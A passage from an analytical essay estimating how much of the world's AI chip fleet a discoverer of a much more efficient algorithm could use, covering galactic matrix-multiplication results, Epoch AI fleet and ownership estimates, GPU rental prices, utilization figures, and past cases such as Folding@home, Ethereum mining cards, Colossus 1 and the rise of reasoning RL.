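Hippke also slowed the computer down without reducing its memory, which makes old machines look more capable than they were. The tester in Chess Engines Diary guessed that a 286, a processor from the early 1980s, might manage 100 positions per second but would have far too little memory for Stockfish 17.1's neural network. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old PC, and that the oldest machines might not be able to run it at all. Hippke draws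 the same conclusion for advanced AI. If it depends on something existing machines lack, such as large amounts of fast memory, it will have to wait until companies build new ones.

### Faster matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication ought to be the easiest case, since AI chips are designed for it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two n by n matrices can take a number of operations proportional to about n^2.25, instead of the usual n³. If both methods had the same constant factor, the new one would need about 1,450 times fewer operations at n = 16,384. Every transformer and any new algorithm that used large matrices would benefit.

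No GPU runs faster because of it. OpenAI proved that such a method exists without constructing one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit version. It packs many polynomial multiplications into fewer and uses them to build a method for multiplying matrices in blocks, which a program applies recursively to smaller blocks. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are so large that it would be faster only on matrices far beyond any practical size. If its constant were a million times the ordinary method's, the two would be equally fast on matrices with 100 million rows and 100 million columns. Storing one such matrix as 16-bit numbers would fill the memory of 250,000 H100s.

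Here too the two lines cross, but at a size far beyond what any computer can handle. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, likewise concludes that the result would not change practical computing. Maier also describes a second paper, which OpenAI released in November, with a proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. OpenAI formalized this result in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs. The paper also gives a minimum for matrices of any particular size, n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, which the Lean version doesn't cover. If that minimum is right, an exact general method at n = 16,384 would need at least about 1/2,900 of the ordinary number of multiplications.

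The method Volker Strassen published in 1969 has small constants, and engineers do use it. It divides each matrix into quarters and gets the answer from seven half-size multiplications instead of eight, but needs some extra additions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests one round of this on an H100 with 8-bit numbers. The GPU handles smaller matrices less efficiently, so eight half-size multiplications take 1.10 to 1.13 times as long as one full-size multiplication. Seven therefore take only 1 to 4 percent less time than the full-size multiplication, and the additions and other steps take more time than that saves. The complete program took a median of 1.32 times as long as the ordinary method. It wasn't tuned for the H100, so better code might narrow the gap.

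Other programs have done better. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) cites effective GPU versions, including one that applies Strassen's method up to four times over with 64-bit numbers. The full title of *FalconGEMM* (2026) claims speeds above the hardware's peak. That is possible if engineers calculate speed from the number of operations the ordinary method would have needed, since the chip does fewer. But four rounds of Strassen's method remove at most 41 percent of the multiplications, which makes a chip less than twice as fast.

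## Surveys of installed chips and their use

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips weren't running yet, because data centers take time to install them. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer buys the chips, which would lengthen the delay between the recorded sale and operation.

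The stock of chips tripled during 2025 and has kept growing nearly as fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

These rates give a rough estimate for the end of 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments for the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100e from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, and about 580,000 from AMD, Amazon and Huawei together, a total of 4.5 million. If shipments grew 2.5-fold per year from that level, manufacturers would ship about 33 million H100e during 2026, raising the total from 20 million to about 53 million. Multiplying 20 million by 2.6 gives almost the same total. With an installation delay of three to six months, 33 to 42 million H100e would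 be operating at the end of 2026.

The best-known AI companies use less of this compute than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were operating.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
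| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

In May, Epoch AI judged that these five developers combined probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 percent of 16 million but 51 percent of 12 million, so the May conclusion holds only if installation was fairly quick. The rest of the fleet probably does many jobs, such as running smaller companies' language models, generating images and choosing which posts and ads people see.

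OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining share of the operating fleet. In May, outside forecasters expected each of them to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centers by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI took to mean another fourfold increase in computing capacity. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, or 17 to 21 percent of the operating fleet. In a naive illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the two companies start with a combined 20 percent and grow a third faster than the world total. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. The two companies would then control most of the world's AI chips around 2030, the year in Scott Alexander's scenario. But they can't outgrow the rest of the industry indefinitely, and worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

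### How analysts count chips they can't see

Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the revenue it reports. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Analysts use Nvidia's remarks to investors to split this revenue among chip types, then divide each amount by an estimated price. For example, if customers spent $30 billion on a chip that cost $30,000, they bought a million of them.

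The 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about two. Its estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips. They cover only the largest chip designers and don't subtract retired chips. Retirement has made little difference so far because the fleet has grown so quickly that most of its capacity is less than two years old.

Estimating what each developer uses takes more steps, because developers rarely say which chips they have. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100s. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so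 the same power would support 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI added the two generations in the proportions Nvidia sold them, which gave the estimate of 1.74 million H100e.

As a check, Epoch AI used the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 to estimate the company's spending rate at the end of the year, then divided that rate by typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million, which is close to the original estimate. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had reasons to understate its competitor's capacity.

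### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI rates each chip in H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing its peak speed on dense 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. It cautions that the conversion works best for training models, which usually depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Two chips with the same H100e rating can perform very differently on an algorithm that depends on memory.

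The H200, for example, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and its bandwidth is 4.8 trillion bytes per second instead of 3.35 trillion. In early September 2026, an H200 rented for $4.56 an hour and an H100 for $3.28, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H200 cost 39 percent more to rent and has 43 percent more bandwidth, although both chips count as one H100e.

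Analysts could use the fleet's total H100e as a rough measure of how much memory traffic it can handle, and the error for a memory-limited algorithm would probably be modest. A GB200 chip moves about 8 trillion bytes per second, 2.4 times as many as an H100, which is close to its rating of 2.53 H100e.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) count is much less accurate for an algorithm that can't use tensor cores. On general-purpose units, a GB200 chip does about 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second and an H100 does 67 trillion, so the GB200 is worth about 1.2 H100s, less than half its rating. A fleet rated at 50 million H100e and made up entirely of GB200 chips would do the work of only about 24 million H100s. Nvidia has put most of its recent improvement into the tensor cores that transformers use, so the overstatement grows as companies replace older chips.

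The index in Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, so it would probably describe a memory-limited algorithm better than H100e does. But it measures how well chips run today's models, and nobody knows what mix of arithmetic, memory and communication an unfamiliar algorithm would need.

### Who could redirect the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But owners may not be free to use their chips, because they may have rented them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and that Google has rented out many chips that its own AI laboratory might like to have. The share of the fleet available to run a new algorithm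 therefore depends on contracts and existing users as well as on ownership.

OpenAI, for example, is a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and development, including training, and serving its products. If it stopped all its other research, it could give a new algorithm about 870,000 H100e, or 5 percent of an operating fleet of 16 million. It could do this within days or weeks, because it already controls the chips and has software for assigning jobs to them. This would mostly delay experiments, since Epoch AI estimates that they used more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did.

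The other half of the fleet serves about a billion people, and diverting those chips would be expensive. In May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year, while its compute spending was heading toward about $24 billion a year. Even if all its chips had been serving customers, the average chip would have earned almost twice what it cost. A company would need great confidence in a new algorithm to give up that revenue, although it could take chips from free users first.

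A developer also does not control all the chips that run its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, and serving them may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total and notes that a developer may be unable to move such compute to research.

Over several months, a frontier developer can find capacity more easily by using newly installed chips. If its fleet quadruples each year, it doubles in six months. OpenAI could therefore have assigned about 1.7 million H100e of new chips to a new algorithm in the first half of 2026 without taking any from its users. These would be ordinary GPUs it had already arranged to rent, so the algorithm wouldn't have to wait for a new chip design. OpenAI would still have to deny the extra capacity to whoever was expecting it.

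Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e sold to it or built for it by the end of 2025. About 4 million of these are operating, a quarter of the world's operating total. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. The other half, about 2 million H100e or 12 percent of the world's operating fleet, supports Google DeepMind and internal services such as recommendations.

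How DeepMind divides its chips between research and serving users isn't public. If the split is the same as OpenAI's, DeepMind could redirect about 800,000 H100e within weeks, again 5 percent of the fleet. Google would then have about as many chips available at short notice as OpenAI, though it owns more than twice as many as OpenAI rents. Taking chips from recommendation systems would hurt Google's advertising business, and taking them from cloud customers would mean breaking contracts or waiting for them to end.

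Many of those contracts are long. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips under agreements that last several years, which give it secure control of the chips and prevent their owners from using them for anything else. A cloud company with no large AI laboratory of its own could therefore have millions of chips and a valuable algorithm, but need its customers' permission to run the algorithm on those chips. It could offer to pay for access, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center.

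A university group would have to rent nearly all of its compute. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying an average of $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a million dollars rents about 500 H100s for a month, roughly 0.001 percent of the operating fleet.

| Discoverer | Share of the fleet within weeks | Larger share, at a heavy cost |
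|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (OpenAI) | 5%, by stopping other research | 11%, by also cutting off its users |
| Cloud company (Google) | 5%, by stopping DeepMind's other research | 12%, by taking all internal compute; 25%, by also taking its cloud customers' chips |
| University group with $1 million | 0.001%, for one month | Depends on investors or a partner |

A large algorithmic advantage would make even these small shares equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. With a 250-fold advantage, a frontier developer using 5 percent of the fleet would have the equivalent of 12 times the entire fleet running transformers. With a 2.5-fold advantage, it would have the equivalent of 12 percent of the fleet, about what OpenAI already had in total. A 250-fold advantage would make the university's 500 chips equivalent to about 125,000 H100s running transformers, or 7 percent of OpenAI's 2025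 fleet.

A university group might be able to get enough compute to prove that the algorithm works. If Byrnes is right that training a brain-like system takes 2 × 10²² operations, a run at 10 percent utilization would use about 56,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $150,000. At 0.1 percent utilization, it would cost $15 million, which few university groups could pay without outside money. A group that proved its method could then look for investors or sell it to a company with a large fleet. A sale could put millions of chips to work on the algorithm within months, but the buyer would control them.

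How much compute a discoverer could use also depends on its country. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Even if a Chinese discoverer could use every AI chip in the country, it would have only about twice the share that OpenAI or Google could redirect within weeks. The chips in China are also spread among smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

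### The price of more chips

Anyone who discovered such an algorithm and wanted to rent more GPUs would face a tight market. By May 2026, GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in the spring, reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent and described a run on GPUs at large and small cloud companies.

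Prices have fluctuated since then, mostly at a higher level. The H100's price was $3.28 in early September, up 22 percent from a month before, although the chip was four years old. Nebius, another cloud company, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent on October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). The lower figure of $2.74 for mid-October comes from a different index, so it may not mean that rents fell.

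Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices over a longer period. The median for chips released in 2024 or later rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though part of that rise could come from changes in which chips were on offer. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. That fall suggests the oldest GPUs are easier to get, and a group with a 250-fold advantage might want them. But there doesn't seem to be a large reserve of unrented recent chips. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

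A valuable new algorithm would push prices higher still. Jacob Cannell, who estimated that a brain-sized system would need about one GPU per copy, expects that GPU prices would "just skyrocket" if such systems existed, at least until factories could make more chips. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting an H100 costs $24,000 a year. If one copy running on that chip did work worth $200,000 a year, a business would profit at any rent below about $23 an hour, more than eight times as much. At that rent, the university's million dollars would rent 60 chips for a month instead of 500.

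Higher prices would move chips from less profitable work, such as generating images or answering free users' questions, to the new algorithm without shrinking the fleet. The share of the world's chips running the algorithm could therefore rise quickly even as the discoverer's own share became more expensive to expand. This depends on other companies being able to use the algorithm. If only the discoverer had it, there would be one new bidder for chips, and the price would rise much less.

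Before anyone else knew what the algorithm could do, its discoverer could rent available chips at the existing price. Afterward, companies with long contracts or their own chips would have the advantage, because their costs wouldn't change. Cannell's point is therefore a serious problem for a small group but much less of one for OpenAI or Google.

### How well companies use the chips they have

A new algorithm's advantage depends on how well the existing algorithm uses the same chips. In 2026, the technology news site The Information reported on an internal memo from xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. The memo put the company's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) at about 11 percent. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent.

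According to Together AI, Dan Fu, who leads its kernel research, estimates lower utilization across the industry. He puts it at often only about 20 percent for leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often in the single digits for running finished models.

The gap between 20 and 40 percent comes largely from which peak speed the measured speed is divided by. An H100 can do about 989 trillion dense operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Meta reported that it trained its largest Llama 4 model with 8-bit numbers at 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, which is 20 percent of the 8-bit peak and 39 percent of the 16-bit peak.

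DeepSeek's published figures give a similar result. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 343 trillion operations per second on each GPU.

| Training run | Main number format | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
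|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, largest model (2024) | 16-bit | 380–430 | 38–43% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 8-bit | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 4, largest model (2025) | 8-bit | 390 | 39% | 20% |

All three runs did about the same amount of useful work per second. The 40 percent assumed for transformers in the earlier examples is therefore consistent with Fu's 20 percent, since those examples used the 16-bit peak. A fair comparison measures both algorithms against the same peak. A new algorithm that reaches 10 percent of the 16-bit peak takes four times as long per operation as these training runs, not twice as long, as a comparison with Fu's 20 percent would suggest.

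The xAI figure is harder to interpret because the published reports don't make clear whether it was an ordinary MFU or an average over the whole fleet, including idle chips. The Information explained low utilization partly by saying that training is "bursty", with periods of low activity while researchers study their results and decide what to do next. That explanation is about idle chips, but engineers normally calculate MFU for a job while it is running, so time between jobs doesn't count.

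If the figure was an ordinary MFU, xAI's programs were running at less than a third of the speed its rivals aimed for. If it was an average over the fleet, the programs might have run at 35 percent while the chips were busy only about a third of the time. Then a new algorithm could have used the idle chips without displacing anything, which would have raised xAI's obtainable share. But the algorithm would still have run more slowly than a transformer on the chips it used, so xAI's low average wouldn't have improved the algorithm's advantage per busy chip.

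### Room for the newcomer and the incumbent

If a major company really runs transformers at 11 percent utilization, a new algorithm running at 10 percent has almost no disadvantage. A thousandfold algorithmic gain would then make it about 900 times more efficient on the same chips, instead of the 250 times calculated with transformers at 40 percent.

This assumes that the new algorithm could reach 10 percent on a cluster of that size, and xAI's experience gives reason to doubt it. Its engineers had Nvidia's best chips, arranged as Nvidia recommends, and an algorithm that thousands of people had spent years tuning. If hardware failures and slow communication between chips cut their utilization from 40 percent to 11, the same problems could cut an unfamiliar algorithm's from 10 percent to less than 3. Its advantage would then be back to 250. Low utilization favors the new algorithm only when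 the transformer itself is the cause, because problems with the cluster hurt both algorithms.

A new algorithm looks more competitive when companies run finished models, because transformers' low utilization there comes from the method itself. Byrnes's estimates implied that a brain-like system would cost forty times as much to run as transformers, assuming transformers reach 40 percent utilization. If they reach only 5 percent, a brain-like system at 10 percent would cost five times as much.

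Because utilization is low, transformers could also run much faster on the same chips. H100s can reach 80 to 85 percent of their peak on large matrix multiplications, so a training run at 20 percent of the 8-bit peak could in principle become about four times faster. Together AI presents this gap as the main reason to expect more progress from existing hardware, and Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers, which newer chips process faster still. Engineers are unlikely to achieve the full speedup, since no large model spends its whole training run multiplying matrices under ideal conditions. But coding agents that can tune kernels for days without help should make some of it easier to achieve.

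Such improvements would barely affect a newcomer with a thousandfold gain. Running at 10 percent, it would still have a 125-fold advantage over a transformer at 80 percent. With a tenfold gain, a newcomer running at 10 percent would have a ninefold advantage over transformers at 11 percent, but only a 2.5-fold advantage over those at 40 percent and a 1.25-fold advantage over those at 80. A company with a modestly better algorithm might therefore get more from its chips by improving its existing software, and it could start without taking chips away from paying users.

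## Past cases of installed machines turned to new work

Several large groups of computers have changed uses since 2020. In some cases the machines went to new users within weeks, and in others most of them were never put to comparable work again.

### Home computers in spring 2020

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. People install its program on their own computers, and the project's servers send each computer a piece of the work. About 30,000 devices were taking part at the start of 2020. After the project turned to the virus that causes COVID-19, more than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* The total passed a million in less than three months.

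*SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020) puts Folding@home's peak performance at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, with about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores running. Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, could do a fifth as much. Merritt's *Virus War Goes Viral*, an Nvidia blog post, gives a figure of more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and dates the milestone to March 25, ten days after the call for help.

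The lower figure is based on a cautious assumption that each GPU did only 1.67 trillion operations per second, a third of what a good gaming card from 2014 could do. But it is also generous, because it roughly doubles the GPUs' total by counting the operations that an ordinary PC processor would have needed for the same work. Without that conversion, the whole network did about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 7,900 H100s could match that rate on their general-purpose units.

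The work split easily because the pieces didn't depend on each other. To study one protein, the researchers started many short simulations from different shapes of the molecule. Each simulation ran on its own computer, and the researchers later combined the results into a statistical map of the protein's shapes and how often it moves between them. A volunteer's machine contacted the servers only to collect a piece of work and to return the result tens of minutes to a few days later, so a slow home connection was good enough.

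The project's servers were the bottleneck. Greg Bowman, its director, said the project had so many users that it ran out of simulations to send them, and that incoming data overloaded the servers, according to an article on blockcast.cc. A volunteer who had contributed a 32-core workstation complained in Gulliver.Workstation's *New bottleneck demands WU optimization* that computers were now idle, waiting for work. Microsoft, Oracle and other companies helped the project expand its servers, and an emergency grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for more, according to NSF's *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19*. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the donated capacity went unused in those weeks.

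Folding@home had been running since 2000 and its software already worked on GPUs, so the two weeks were only the time it took to recruit machines. The system for handing out work still caused delays, even though the task was extremely easy to divide.

### Ethereum's mining cards

Until 2022, people called miners ran GPUs day and night to solve puzzles for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and the network paid them in new coins. On September 15, 2022, these GPUs lost their main use when Ethereum's developers replaced mining with a system in which people who pledge coins as security confirm the transactions.

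Miners were then making about 900 trillion guesses at the puzzle per second. An RTX 3070, a common gaming card, could make about 60 million per second, so the network was as fast as about 15 million of those cards. The number of GPUs is uncertain because miners used many models and some had special mining machines.

Mining itself required GPUs to make scattered memory reads. For each guess, a card read 64 pieces of 128 bytes each from unpredictable places in a table of about 5 gigabytes. That comes to 8,192 bytes per guess, or 490 billion bytes per second on an RTX 3070. This is more than the 448 billion Nvidia lists for the card because miners ran the memory faster than its standard setting. The whole network read about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second, which equals the combined memory bandwidth of about 2.2 million H100s.

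Programs with scattered memory access can therefore sometimes use all of a GPU's memory bandwidth. Ethereum's designers chose this puzzle so that companies would gain little by building special chips for it. However, the puzzle used every byte of each piece it fetched, and each card could work alone. A brain-like program might not have these properties.

Few of the cards seem to have moved to AI, but there is no reliable count. HIVE, a Canadian mining company, had about 38,000 professional-grade Nvidia cards, and planned to rent them out for AI and other computing. That is about 0.25 percent of 15 million. CoreWeave also began as an Ethereum miner, and became one of the largest AI cloud companies. It had more than 250,000 GPUs by the end of 2024, but most were H100s and similar chips bought new. Its experience in running GPUs was much more useful for AI than its old cards were. Other miners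 sold their cards to gamers, turned them off, or switched to smaller cryptocurrencies, whose mining revenue couldn't support so many machines.

Memory was one obstacle. Most mining cards had 6 to 12 gigabytes, since the puzzle needed only 5. Training a language model in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, or 14 cards with 8 gigabytes each.

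Those 14 cards would also have to exchange results after every training step, and miners had saved money on connections. A typical rig held perhaps ten cards on a cheap motherboard, each with a link that could carry at most about a gigabyte per second. Sending one set of 16-bit updates for the 7-billion-parameter model, 14 gigabytes, takes 14 seconds over such a link, compared with 16 milliseconds over the H100's NVLink. Many rigs were connected to each other only through the internet.

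There was also little demand for other work the cards could do. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ran on a single gaming card, came out three weeks before the switch, and ChatGPT came out two months after it. If the switch had happened a few years later, owners might have found more work for the cards, since each could run a small model.

Outside the largest mining warehouses, the fleet probably couldn't have run even one brain-like program, so counting chips would have been very misleading. If such a program needs 100 terabytes of memory and reads its synapses in scattered 32-byte blocks, 15 million cards with 8 gigabytes each have enough total memory for 1,200 copies and enough total bandwidth for 2,300. But each copy would occupy 12,500 cards in more than a thousand rigs, and rigs on home internet connections couldn't exchange signals every millisecond.

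### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

AI data centers don't have these weaknesses, and a new user can take over an entire site. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the site in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI had trained its Grok models. Its capacity is about 300,000 H100e, which is a quarter of what Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and about 2 percent of the world's operating fleet at that time.

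xAI had needed 122 days to build the first part of the site in 2024, with 100,000 GPUs, and that was unusually fast. Renting an existing site removes the wait for construction and chips. Anthropic's software also already ran on Nvidia GPUs, so its engineers could install programs that they were using elsewhere.

One explanation of the deal is that the site's mixture of chips suited inference (running finished models) better than training. In 2025 xAI said that Colossus had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, or about 276,000 H100 equivalents, counting each GB200 as 2.53. In ordinary training, all the chips must finish a step before any of them starts the next. If each chip gets the same amount of work, the GB200s spend 60 percent of their time waiting, and the site performs like 230,000 H100s. During inference, each group of chips can run its own copy of the model without waiting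 for the rest.

The mixture of chips is a real but small disadvantage for training. By this calculation, the site loses 17 percent of its capacity, and engineers could recover much of that by giving faster chips more examples or by running a separate job on each type. xAI had itself trained on this mixture, and the mixture alone can't explain its reported utilization of only 11 percent. xAI may have rented out the site simply because it had a larger and newer one, Colossus 2, while Anthropic had more customers than it could easily serve.

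The claim would matter more for a single brain-like learner spread over the whole site. Its parts might have to synchronize every millisecond, as in Lu and colleagues' simulation, and engineers might struggle to divide the learner into unequal pieces.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The machines at Colossus 1 changed users but kept running transformers. Companies also began to run a different kind of training, reinforcement learning (RL), on chips they had bought mostly for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In RL for reasoning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts.

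OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, followed by the full o1 in December and o3 on April 16, 2025. OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as to train o1, which it had released about four months earlier. By July 2025, xAI had used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4, according to the forum page *tdko's Shortform*.

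A company can scale up a new method this quickly only while the method uses a small part of its compute. Suppose RL starts with 1 percent of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every four months. It would take up the entire budget after eight months, and could then grow only as fast as the fleet. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to reach the limits of their infrastructure within one to two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Neither company has published the share that RL started with.

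The reassigned chips produced large gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

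Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that in the same few months as the change in RL, companies also started letting models write out their reasoning and spend more compute on each answer. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration, possibly because it tested models under conditions that RL training hadn't targeted.

RL is a useful test because it uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining does. The model writes its attempts one word at a time, as it does for customers, and this can take most of the computing. Some attempts are also much longer than others, so chips can sit nearly idle while the last few finish. If writing the attempts runs at 5 percent utilization, in line with Dan Fu's estimate for running finished models, each operation takes about four times as long as in pretraining. Companies still expanded RL because what the models learned justified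 the lost speed.

That supports the argument for using a new algorithm on badly matched chips, at least when the mismatch reduces efficiency by a factor of four. But companies could generate the attempts with their existing software for serving customers and update the weights with their pretraining software, so they mainly had to connect the two.

Having the chips wasn't enough to make the change happen everywhere at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while a similar change appeared in Anthropic's models only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused both, though Anthropic's speed-up is usually attributed to AI agents helping to write its code. If nostalgebraist is right, a company with plenty of GPUs and able engineers took about a year longer than its rival to get the full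 benefit of a method whose basic idea was public. Anthropic may have had other priorities, so the year isn't a measure of how long the engineering took.

### OpenAI's pretraining in 2026

While RL was expanding, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved. In November 2026, its chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of its own code that the models hadn't seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

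Most of the improvement in pretraining loss after GPT-4 came very recently. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

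The change could have come from better methods, more compute, or both. A scaling law can convert the drop in loss into effective compute, but the result depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which OpenAI hasn't published for its test data. The table uses the slope of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers to show how much more effective compute a developer needs to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76.

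| Assumed unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss at GPT-4's level | Avoidable loss at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 7-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 16-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 42-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 134-fold |

OpenAI had enough chips to cover much of this range without a better method. A training run on 300,000 H100 equivalents, about a sixth of its fleet at the end of 2025, would perform roughly 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. That is about fifty times as many as GPT-4's training used.

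Better methods could also have produced a gain of that size. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a total of about 44 times if the gains multiply. These tests used at most 10¹⁹ operations and judged models by easy benchmark questions, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's largest runs. It does suggest that much apparent algorithmic progress comes from better choosing and cleaning of text.

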